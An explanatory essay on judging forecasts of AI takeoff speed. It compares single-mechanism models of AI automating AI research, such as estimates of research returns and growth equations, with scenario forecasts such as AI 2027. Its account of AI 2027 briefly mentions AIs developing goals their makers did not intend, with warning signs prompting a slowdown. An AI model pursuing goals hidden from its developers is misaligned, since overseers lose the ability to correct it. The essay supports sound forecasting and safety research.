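# How to weigh single-mechanism and scenario-based forecasts of AI takeoff

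## The two kinds of forecast and the terms needed to compare them

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at AI research to far beyond human ability. Forecasters disagree about whether it will last months, years or decades. The length matters because a short takeoff would leave governments, companies and safety researchers little time to respond to one system before the next arrived. Some forecasts of a fast takeoff rest on one dominant cause, usually AI speeding up AI research. Other forecasts describe a whole imagined course of events, present several such courses, or spread probability over many routes and speeds.

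### Start date and speed

A forecaster can expect takeoff to begin late and still expect it to go fast. The AI Futures Project's quantitative *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts the start and speed of takeoff separately. It measures takeoff from the automated coder, an AI that can replace a leading developer's entire coding staff, to superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Eli Lifland, one of the model's makers, put his median date for the automated coder in mid-2032. He gave superintelligence a 30% chance of following in under a year and a 60% chance of following in under three.

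The two quantities may still affect each other. In the model, simulations with an early start also tend to have a fast takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's colleague, was unsure this is right. Part of him thought a late takeoff should be extremely fast, because vast amounts of computing power would have accumulated by then. Doubt about a near date is therefore not a reason to expect a slow takeoff.

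Some forecasts cover only the start date. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a model with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. METR presents it as a forecast of when AI will automate research and says it does not forecast takeoff, since the model does not separate software engineering from research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments.

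### Two measures of speed

The most common measure of takeoff is the time between two milestones, so its result depends heavily on which two are chosen. In his book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom measures from human-level AI to superintelligence. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, focused on an earlier period, from AI that falls short of humans but already has a huge impact to human-level AI. Suppose AI first has that impact in 2027, reaches human level in 2032 and becomes superintelligent in 2033. Takeoff then lasts five years on Davidson's measure and one year on Bostrom's, even though the dates are the same. In the running example used in later sections, a fast takeoff means less than one year from automated coder to superintelligence.

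Other authors measure how many years of ordinary progress fit into one year. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI advances into months or less. They calculate that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, if research effort keeps producing progress at the rates that historical data suggest and no other bottleneck emerges. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a similar ratio, a century of progress in under ten years, but applies it to technology in general. The two ratios could differ, because progress in AI software could speed up tenfold while laboratories and factories lagged far behind.

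To convert one measure into the other, a forecaster has to estimate the distance between the milestones. At a steady ten times the ordinary pace of progress, getting from the automated coder to superintelligence takes one year if the gap is ten years of ordinary progress, and three years if it is thirty.

### From Good's argument to models and stories

The idea that one mechanism could produce a fast takeoff goes back to a 1965 argument by the mathematician I. J. Good, published in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966). *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) quotes the central passage. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. He argues that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than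 people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

The argument gives a direction but not a rate. Each improvement might be harder to find than the one before, and each cycle of the loop takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats the length of each cycle, the generation time, as central to how explosive the growth can become.

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated AI takeoff on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a wiki table of the main positions, lists Yudkowsky as expecting little change in the world before AI crosses a critical threshold, after which one project pulls far ahead of everyone else. Hanson expected large changes before that point and no such leader. He granted that an AI-based economy would grow faster than today's, but disputed that a single AI system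 would outgrow the rest of the world. The debate was therefore as much about how concentrated growth would be as about how fast it would be. The label "slow takeoff" can also mislead, because the researcher Paul Christiano, whose view carries that label in the table, thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely.

Later writers turned to the economics of growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* traces several models to a theory that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, in which new ideas get harder to find as research goes on. If AI replaces human researchers, the outcome depends on whether the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems (the next section gives the equations). These models are still new, and although Kokotajlo called the AI Futures Model the best available on its subject, he trusted it less on takeoff speed than on the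 start date.

Forecasters wrote scenarios during the same period that they developed the models. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, from 2021, follows a single detailed timeline. *AI 2027*, which he, Lifland and others published in April 2025, combines a much longer story with numerical forecasts.

### Causes, detail and spread

The conclusion of a single-mechanism forecast depends mainly on one causal process being strong enough. A scenario forecast describes a concrete course of events, or several contrasting ones. A hedged forecast spreads probability over several mechanisms, speeds or outcomes. These labels overlap because the first describes how many causes a forecast relies on, the second how detailed it is, and the third how widely it spreads probability.

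*AI 2027* is the best example of the overlap because it is a very detailed story driven mostly by one mechanism. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, summarizes the plot in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*: coding agents become good enough in 2027 to boost AI research substantially, and the resulting explosion reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The story also includes espionage, a government committee and a boom in robot factories, but AI doing AI research sets the pace of the takeoff. The two endings differ in whether the leading developer slows down after warning signs that its AI has goals of its own. The story therefore allows for different outcomes of takeoff, with hardly any variation in its cause.

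The AI 2027 team was more uncertain than its single story suggests. In an interview on episode *50* (2026) of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Lifland said the team saw 2027 as close to the single most likely year, though his own median for a superhuman coder was 2030. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% probability to the particular goals that the story assigns to its AIs. The supplements to AI 2027 give the distributions that the story leaves out. One of them, *Timelines Forecast* (2025), treats the start date separately from the takeoff.

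Davidson and colleagues rely on more causes, though they tell no story. They describe three feedback loops: AI improves AI software on a fixed stock of chips, AI designs better chips, and robots build more chips. They put the chance that progress accelerates at about 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three, setting aside obstacles such as regulation and war. The two added loops raise the chance of a *fast* takeoff by less than these figures suggest. Training a new model takes about three months, but building a chip factory takes years, so much of the extra probability belongs to slower explosions.

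The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold and whether a binding international agreement exists. Of the 512 possible combinations, it discarded those it judged inconsistent or implausible, along with some plausible ones it judged irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into roughly ten scenarios. It calls the result "not predictive". A set of contrasting scenarios like this becomes a hedged forecast only when someone assigns probabilities to the scenarios, including a probability that none of them happens.

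| Forecast | Causes of the speed-up | Detail | Spread of probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | One: machines design better machines | A short argument | None; the explosion is certain once the machine exists |
| Chan and colleagues | Mainly one: the software loop | A mechanism and four frictions | Stated in words, with no overall figure |
| *AI 2027* | Mainly one: the software loop | A long story with two endings | One route to superintelligence in the story; distributions in the supplements |
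| Davidson and colleagues | Three feedback loops | Loops and time lags, no story | 50%, 75% and 90% for acceleration |
| Lifland, for the AI Futures Project | Mainly automated software research, with an allowance for hardware and the wider economy | Milestones, no story | 30% for under one year, 60% for under three |
| Centre for Future Generations | Nine conditions, including automated research | Roughly ten scenarios | No probabilities |

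Sorting the forecasts this way shows which of them an objection applies to. Strong evidence that the software loop is too weak would undermine Good's argument, Chan and colleagues' paper and *AI 2027*, however different they look. Evidence that the espionage in *AI 2027* is unrealistic would not affect the other two.

### Terms of probability

A probability distribution assigns a share of belief to every possible outcome, and the shares add up to 100%. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to takeoff starting in 2028, 15% to 2029, 10% to 2030, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later years. The mode, or most likely year, is 2028. The median is the year in which the running total reaches 50%. The total is 30% in 2028, 45% in 2029 and 55% in 2030, so the median is 2030. The same forecast can therefore produce a headline of "2028" or "2030", depending on whether the headline uses the mode or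 the median.

The gap between two median dates also need not equal the median time between the events. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave medians of about 2032 for the automated coder and about 2036 for superintelligence, though he noted that recent news might move his dates somewhat earlier. Those medians are four years apart, but his median for the time between the two events was two years. The time until the automated coder and the time from there to superintelligence each have a long tail of slow outcomes, so the median of their total is greater than the sum of their medians.

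A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming another is true. If the forecaster above gives 12% to a takeoff that both starts in 2028 and goes fast, then the probability of a fast takeoff given a 2028 start is 12% divided by the 30% probability of that start, or 40%. A percentage for fast takeoff means little unless the forecaster says whether it assumes that takeoff begins at all, or by some date.

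The base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable cases. If, in a hypothetical record, 4 of 40 past technologies that helped to improve themselves had gone on to explosive growth, the base rate would be 10%. Taking the outside view means starting from the base rate, while taking the inside view means reasoning from the details of the case. A team that adds up its tasks and expects to finish in six months is taking the inside view. If ten similar projects typically took twelve months, the outside-view estimate would be twelve months.

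Much of the difficulty in forecasting takeoff is choosing the comparison. Better chips have long powered the tools used to design better chips without causing an explosion, which counts against expecting one from AI. Chan and colleagues reply that AI takes over a growing share of the research itself, so each advance speeds up more of the process than a better chip ever did. The reply has force, but it is an inside-view reason, based on the specifics of AI, for setting aside the historical record, and it needs its own evidence.

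Past forecasts can be scored on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. For example, Ann and Ben forecast the same twenty events, ten of which happen. Ann gives every event a 50% chance. Ben gives ten events a 90% chance, and nine of them happen. He gives the other ten a 10% chance, and one of them happens. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Ben discriminates well, while Ann does not discriminate at all because she gives every event the same probability.

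The Brier score combines the two qualities in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Ann scores 0.25. Ben scores 0.01 on each of the eighteen forecasts he got right and 0.81 on each of the two he got wrong, for an average of 0.09. Some authors add up the squared errors for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so scores from different studies should be compared only after checking which version each study uses.

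Takeoff will happen at most once, so scoring a forecast of it cannot show whether the probability was reasonable beforehand. A forecaster who gives 30% to a fast takeoff will score 0.49 if it happens and 0.09 if it does not, however good or bad the reasons for choosing 30%. Evidence about accuracy has to come from forecasts on other questions and from the quality of the reasoning.

### The order of the steps

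The first step in weighing the forecasts is to examine each one. For a single-mechanism forecast, this means finding the quantities its conclusion depends on and checking how well anyone has measured them. For a scenario, it means separating the events the conclusion needs from those that only fill out the story. The second step is to check how accurate forecasts have been, both those by experts in general and those about AI in particular. The general record includes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's comparison of "hedgehogs", who reason from one big idea, with "foxes", who draw on many. The third step is to discount whatever makes a forecast convincing without making it more accurate. The last is to combine the forecasts into one probability, write down in advance which events would change it, and choose research and plans that suit the result.

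## Examining a single-mechanism forecast

Several forecasts of a fast takeoff rely on the software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software on a fixed stock of chips. Evaluating such a forecast requires judging whether the loop is strong enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding improvements. That judgment depends on a few numbers and how well we know them.

### The equation of the loop

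The equation comes from Jones's theory of growth. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning the research output that a given amount of computing power yields, and let L stand for the amount of research labour. Software then improves at the rate

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

where δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, represents duplicated effort. Researchers working at the same time repeat some of each other's work and have to coordinate, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by about 1.5. The exponent β, which is above 0, represents ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays constant, each doubling of A lowers the percentage growth rate of software by about a quarter.

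While people do the research, L depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, L depends on the software itself. The philosopher Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sets L = CA in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, where C is the computing power available for research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting CA in place of L gives

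dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

With a fixed stock of chips, δC^λ is a constant k, and the equation becomes dA/dt = kA^m, where the growth exponent m equals 1+λ−β. If m is 1, software grows by the same percentage every year. If m is below 1, the percentage falls as software improves. If m is above 1, the percentage rises, and A reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. Those who use the equation expect it to fit for a while, perhaps over a very large range of capability, until growth runs into some limit.

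Ord notes that setting L equal to CA leaves out human researchers. It also counts every improvement as extra copies of the same AI, so the equation describes growth in the amount of labour rather than in intelligence. He treats the result as something of a lower bound because AI could also do research that makes its successors smarter.

The exponent m exceeds 1 exactly when λ/β exceeds 1. This ratio is r, the returns to software R&D, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. To see why, suppose labour and software both grow at steady percentage rates, g_L and g_A. Dividing Jones's equation by A gives g_A = δL^λA^(−β), which stays constant only if λg_L = βg_A, so software grows λ/β times as fast as research effort.

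Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the threshold with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two AIs. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency in the model goes to infinity at eight months. The threefold increase in papers corresponds to an r of about 0.6, and the 1.5-fold increase to an r of about 1.7.

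Papers on this subject use the letter r for two different quantities. Ord uses it for the exponent 1+λ−β, called m here, while Eth and Davidson use it for the ratio λ/β. The threshold is 1 for both, so the difference is easy to miss, but their scales differ. When λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.5.

### How much depends on one exponent

Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year, so that software initially grows at a rate of 50% a year whatever the value of m. If m is not 1, the solution after t years is A^(1−m) = 1 + (1−m)kt. If m is 0.8, A^0.2 reaches 2 after ten years, so A is 2^5, or 32. If m is 1, A is e^5, or about 148, after ten years. If m is 1.2, A^(−0.2) falls to zero at year ten, so A diverges.

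| Growth exponent m | r, if λ is 0.6 | A after 1 year | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.61 | 7.6 | 25 | 32 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.65 | 12 | 90 | 148 |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.69 | 32 | 100,000 | Diverges |

A small error in one parameter therefore changes the kind of outcome as well as its size. Early measurements are little help in catching the error, because after one year the fastest of the three curves is only about 5% above the slowest, and existing measures of AI progress are much too rough to detect a gap that small.

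### Estimates of r

Before AI takes over the research, researchers can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of human research effort. The best data Eth and Davidson found are on image recognition, from the research group Epoch AI. The efficiency of image recognition algorithms doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and estimated r at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other fields vary more widely.

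| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using training data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The figure for algorithms in general is the weakest. It comes from dividing a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

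Eth and Davidson then raise the estimates by up to a factor of two for techniques that improve a model after its main training, and by up to another factor of two for new capabilities, which efficiency figures do not fully capture. That gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. Because the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, they cut this to about 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of chips. That range includes the threshold of 1, and they conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" but that nobody can be confident either way.

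Davidson and Thomas Houlden set out a similar chain of adjustments in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They define r as λα/β, where α is the share of software progress that comes from thinking rather than from experiments.

| Adjustment | Running estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition data | 1.4 |
| Better software also makes each AI more capable | 2.8 |
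| Improvements after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to invent new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software matures, up to 2030 | 1.2 |

The final estimate of r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that r is above 1, the threshold for accelerating progress. Only the first row is estimated directly from data on research and its results. Every later row changes the number by at least 0.5, while the final estimate is only 0.2 above the threshold. If the median were 0.9 instead of 1.2, with a range of the same proportions, the chance of acceleration would drop to about 45%.

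The adjustment for capability, which converts a smarter AI into an equivalent number of extra copies, deserves the most scrutiny. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, while studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden settle on 2. They also estimate r from efficiency alone and get 1 to 2, which they take as a sign that r is still fairly likely to exceed 1. However, that estimate omits the table's two cuts for computing power, which together multiply it by about 0.4 and would lower the range to about 0.4 to 0.8. The case for acceleration on a fixed stock of chips therefore depends heavily on how many extra copies a smarter AI is worth.

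*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects to any conversion of research quality into quantity. If enough weak researchers always match a strong one, then some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper treats this as implausible and instead tracks both the share of research tasks that AI can do and its output per unit of computing power on those tasks. Extra copies do not help with a task that none of them can do, so efficiency data alone are a poor guide to the loop's strength. They could overstate it for that reason, or understate it, since an AI that learns to do the missing tasks may speed up research more than any number of copies would.

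### From acceleration to speed

If r is above 1, progress accelerates, but takeoff could still last longer than a year. Davidson and Houlden simulate how fast progress would become, starting from AI that can replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. They think this starting point is probably close to the superhuman coder in *AI 2027*.

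The forecast depends mainly on three parameters. The initial speed-up is how many times faster software progress becomes when this AI arrives, compared with 2020 to 2024. Its estimated range is 2 to 32, with a median of 8. The returns, r, determine whether the pace then rises or falls. The distance to the limits of software, estimated at 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates, determines how long the process can go on. The forecast comes from drawing values at random from these ranges many times and counting the outcomes.

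In about 60% of the simulations, more than three years of AI progress happen in less than one year. In about 20%, more than ten years do. A year of progress includes gains from both software and computing power, and Davidson and Houlden attribute half of it to software. Since their simulations hold chips fixed, making three years of progress in one year requires software to advance at six times its recent pace.

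Acceleration contributes less to these results than the name "intelligence explosion" suggests. If software progress initially speeds up eightfold and then stays at that pace, it advances eight years in one year, equal to four years of overall progress. The forecast's range for the initial speed-up gives about a 60% chance of at least sixfold and a 17% chance of at least twentyfold, so a constant pace would produce nearly the same one-year results as the full simulation. Acceleration matters more over shorter periods. The simulation gives about a 40% chance of three years of progress in four months, roughly twice the chance at a constant pace.

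The initial speed-up therefore needs as much checking as r, and the evidence for it is thin. One source is a survey of five researchers, whose estimates of the speed-up in overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times. Another is the model's own equation, in which 900 times as much research labour makes software progress 15 times faster. Measurements of how much AI speeds up research today could narrow the range.

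Software can improve rapidly for a while even if r is below 1. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in under a year before progress slows further. When r is above 1, progress accelerates, but the acceleration can be gradual. With r at 2.5 and Davidson and Houlden's median allowance for duplicated effort and scarce computing power, software has to double about five times before its rate of improvement doubles.

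In the simulation, the chance of a takeoff that lasts less than one year is roughly 60% if superintelligence is three years of ordinary progress beyond the automated coder, and roughly 20% if it is ten years beyond.

Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and "don't put much faith in the specific numbers". It assumes that nobody pauses to check safety or legal risk, that better software keeps improving capabilities as much as it has in recent years, and that AI finds no radically new way to make progress. Earlier, weaker AI systems may also have used up the easy improvements before full automation arrives. In the other direction, the simulation leaves out improvements in chips and growth in their number, both of which would probably continue. The results also depend a good deal on when the simulation starts. When Davidson and Houlden model automation as gradual,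 with correspondingly higher r and more room for improvement, the chance of ten years of progress in one rises from 20% to 32%.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need chips to run the experiments that show them what works. Chan and colleagues list limits on computing power and data among the frictions that may slow software progress. Past growth in computing power may have produced much of the software progress that the estimates of r attribute to researchers. Larger machines also gave researchers new problems with easy solutions, which they would not get from a fixed stock of chips.

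Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. A large AI workforce could catch bugs before a run begins, stop failing runs early and work on methods that need few chips, such as better prompts. These are good reasons to expect some progress on fixed hardware, but they don't establish how much, and Eth and Davidson leave that question open.

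The answer depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Davidson and Houlden combine cognitive labour (L) and computing power (C) as L^αC^(1−α), with α at 0.5. In this formula, a hundredfold increase in labour always gives a tenfold increase in research input, however scarce the chips are. This corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1. If the elasticity were below 1, the number of chips would limit research input no matter how much labour was added, and the loop could stall even if past data gave an r well above 1. Davidson and Houlden call the assumption important, but they keep the elasticity at 1 in every simulation, so their 60% leaves out much of the uncertainty about this objection.

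### Training time and the length of the loop

Training a leading model can take months, so a loop that needs a new model for each cycle could not complete a cycle in days. Eth and Davidson answer that developers can spend part of each efficiency gain on shorter training. A thirtyfold gain, for example, could make the next model effectively ten times larger and cut its training time to a third. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which training time has to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. The estimated chance of making three years of progress in one year stayed at about 57%.

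Ord has a deeper objection to the claim that A diverges. The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each gain immediately helped to produce the next. A real loop works in steps, and Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time. He proves that A diverges only if it grows without bound and the generation times add up to a finite total. If successive steps take half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, infinitely many fit into one year. If no step can take less than a day, only finitely many fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Divergence therefore requires the generation time to approach zero quickly enough.

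In the earlier example, with m at 1.2, the continuous equation diverges at year ten. If the loop instead runs once a year and adds 0.5A^1.2 each time, A reaches about 370 in year ten. Growth still speeds up, from 50% in the first year to about 137% in the tenth, but A stays finite.

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software that gives it tools and instructions, but each of these covers a small part of what makes AI better and would soon stop producing gains. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly concludes that when research output is high, the length of the development cycle limits how fast the loop can amplify progress. Ord expects growth to climb from a human pace to a much faster machine pace, stay there for a while, and then level off.

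This argument rules out the infinity but leaves a fast takeoff possible. Ord points out that a steady tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of progress every year without any acceleration. His argument counts most against forecasts of a takeoff within days or weeks. If each new generation of AI took at least a month to build, at most twelve would fit into a year, and the forecaster would have to explain how twelve generations could reach superintelligence.

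### The limits of software

Software on a fixed stock of chips cannot improve forever, so r must eventually fall to zero, but growth can accelerate for a long time first. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) give the example of the human population, which was about 200 million in the year 0 and then doubled five times, taking roughly 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

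Davidson and Houlden estimate how much AI software can still improve by comparing AI with the human brain. They guess that training the first AI able to automate AI research will take 100 to a million times as much computation as a person uses in a lifetime of learning. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore give two to six tenfold gains. They add four to ten more tenfold gains for improving on the brain, for instance with better learning material and more of it than anyone could study in a lifetime. They admit this part involves a fair amount of guesswork. The largest historical gain they cite is about a hundredfold over three years.

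Davidson and Houlden mention Erdil and Barnett (2025), who doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one tenfold gain in algorithms, or about one year of AI progress on Davidson and Houlden's scale. Davidson and Houlden's own range starts at six years, so their simulation gives no weight to Erdil and Barnett's view. Anyone who thinks that view has a reasonable chance of being right should lower the 60% accordingly.

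### Weak input data

Errors in measuring research effort directly affect the estimate of r. The image recognition estimate measures effort by the number of researchers, but their average skill may have changed. If real research effort grew 40% faster than the headcount, the estimate would fall from 1.4 to 1.0, which is the threshold. If the field took in many newcomers who were less productive, the true value would be higher than 1.4.

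Most of the efficiency figures also measure the compute used to train a model, while the equation requires the compute used to run one. Image recognition may also be a poor guide to language models, which are more likely to form the basis of automated research. Eth and Davidson report that a preliminary, unpublished Epoch analysis suggests r is at least as high for language models as for image recognition. This is useful but weak support, because outsiders cannot check the analysis.

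Even better historical data may be a poor guide to full automation, because they come from a period when research labour and computing power grew together at fairly steady rates, close to what economists call a balanced growth path. Full automation would suddenly multiply labour while computing power stayed the same. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the return to research away from that path as work still to do. Ord adds that a finite stretch of data cannot show whether growth will diverge unless the forecaster already knows the form of the equation. An r above 1 in past data is therefore evidence for acceleration, but well short of proof.

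### Several loops together

AI progress as a whole could accelerate even if the software loop is weak, because the two chip loops could add to it. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that r is about 1 or slightly higher for software, comfortably above 1 for chip technology, and "robustly" above 1 for chip production. They give the chip technology loop about a 65% chance of sustaining acceleration on its own and the chip production loop about 80%.

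When loops run together, their r values add up, so two loops that are each too weak to accelerate alone can do so together. If the loops were independent, a 50% chance for software and a 65% chance for chip technology would give about an 83% chance that at least one succeeds. The joint estimate is lower, at 75%, because the same obstacles could weaken both. For example, if extra intelligence helps little with research, every loop would be weaker.

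*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) works out the mathematics of such combinations. It includes feedback between areas of research and an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if all these loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not overturn this result if tasks are automated fast enough. The result makes eventual acceleration more plausible even if the software loop is too weak by itself, but six years is far longer than the running example allows for a fast takeoff. Ord's objection about generation times also applies to this "singularity", and is especially serious for loops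 that include building factories.

Companies can also strengthen the self-improvement loop in each other's research. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, sharing improvements can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single company is. A low r at one company would therefore not be enough to dismiss the forecast.

### A checklist for single-mechanism forecasts

The same questions apply to any forecast that depends on one process.

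1. Which parameter has a threshold, and what happens on each side of it? Check that the threshold concerns the outcome in the forecast. For the software loop, r determines whether progress accelerates, while the length of takeoff also depends on the initial speed-up and the distance to superintelligence.
2. What is the evidence for that parameter? Separate measurements from adjustments, and see whether the uncertainty in any one adjustment is large enough to move the estimate across the threshold. Check too whether the data come from conditions like those in the forecast.
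3. Which brakes does the model omit or hold constant? Look for scarce inputs, minimum delays, physical limits and human decisions to slow down. A wide range of simulated results gives no protection against a brake that is missing from every simulation.
4. What would refute the forecast? A forecast of fast takeoff from software alone would be in serious trouble if full automation made software progress only about twice as fast and r were clearly below 1. It would also fail if software progress stalled whenever computing power for experiments stopped growing, however much AI labour was available. A forecaster who cannot name any such result has not made the mechanism specific enough to test.

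## Examining a scenario forecast

A scenario contains many claims, and most of them can be false without affecting its main conclusion. Examining one means finding out which parts its authors estimated, which parts they invented to fill out the story, and how likely they thought the conclusion was. *AI 2027* is a useful example because Eli Lifland has explained how the team wrote it.

### How the team wrote AI 2027

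Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined them about six months later, Romeo Dean worked part-time on the forecasts of computing power and security, and Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview released in August 2026, Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible given how detailed it was. They tried to write what they thought most likely on timing, government involvement and whether AI would develop goals its makers did not intend. They then added many details they knew were individually improbable.

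The team did not simply choose the most likely event at every point. Lifland gave the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. The chance that it happens at least once in two years is about 52%, but a writer who always picks the most likely outcome would never include it, and the story would be too calm. Lifland thought the team had probably still included too few surprises, though he noted that adding more would have given critics more unlikely events to object to.

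The story's date was Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. He thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that developers had barely begun to train it on those. He thought a few more tenfold increases in that training might be enough. He also thought that, if trends continued, AI would reach the maximum score on every benchmark he knew of by the end of 2027. His median had moved later by the time the story came out, but the date in the story stayed the same.

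The numerical forecasts published with the story affected it to different degrees.

| Forecast | How the team used it |
|---|---|
| Computing power | Finished early and put almost directly into the story |
| AI goals | The team listed several hypotheses and wrote the likeliest into the story |
| Start of takeoff | Written late, mainly to explain the team's reasoning |
| Speed of takeoff | Written late, but used to adjust the spacing between milestones |

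Moving the takeoff to 2028 or 2029, or making it twice as fast or slow, would have required a lot of rewriting, so the team made few such changes. The timelines forecast therefore only weakly confirms the story's date. Its authors chose the date before they built the model and knew which answer would match.

In the takeoff forecast, the team estimated how long each stage between a superhuman coder and superintelligence would take human researchers without the new AI, then divided that time by how much the AI would speed them up. As Lifland roughly recalled, the first stage would take people three years and AI would make the work five times faster, which gives about seven months. The speed-ups came from surveys and rough calculations. The human working times, which Lifland considered the weakest part of the method, came from Kokotajlo's ideas and Lifland's extrapolations from them. If the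 first stage would take people six years instead of three, it would last more than a year with the same speed-up.

The team gave the story two endings to show what success might look like and which decisions would lead there. They also worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were. For some time they tried to write a good ending in which making AI safe required a slowdown longer than two or three months, but they could not find political events that made it believable. The good ending they published requires humanity to be lucky. Their difficulty is some evidence that a longer slowdown would be hard to arrange, though it may also reflect the limits of a few writers' imaginations.

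### Reading the distribution behind the story

A scenario gives each event a single date, so readers have to look elsewhere for the authors' uncertainty. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence was 2028 and Lifland's was about 2031. Both were later than the team's most likely year because the distributions had long tails. Lifland expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow sharply in the 2030s, so if AI has not automated research by then, it could take decades more. In the interview, he put his 20th percentile for the automated coder at about the end of 2027 and his 75th in the late 2030s or around 2040.

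Confusing a forecast's most likely year with its median makes forecasters seem to change their minds more than they have. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to correct several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post*, which had compared the old most likely year with new medians. The project admitted that it had not reported its old medians very prominently. Kokotajlo's median had moved two years, from 2028 to 2030, but comparing the old most likely year, 2027, with the new median makes the change look like three years.

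Lifland's estimates give a rough distribution for the speed of takeoff, measured as the time from automated coder to superintelligence. He gave a 30% chance that it takes less than one year, 50% less than two years, 60% less than three and, in the interview, 80% less than about ten.

| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 30% |
| 1 to 2 years | 20% |
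| 2 to 3 years | 10% |
| 3 to 10 years | 20% |
| Over 10 years | 20% |

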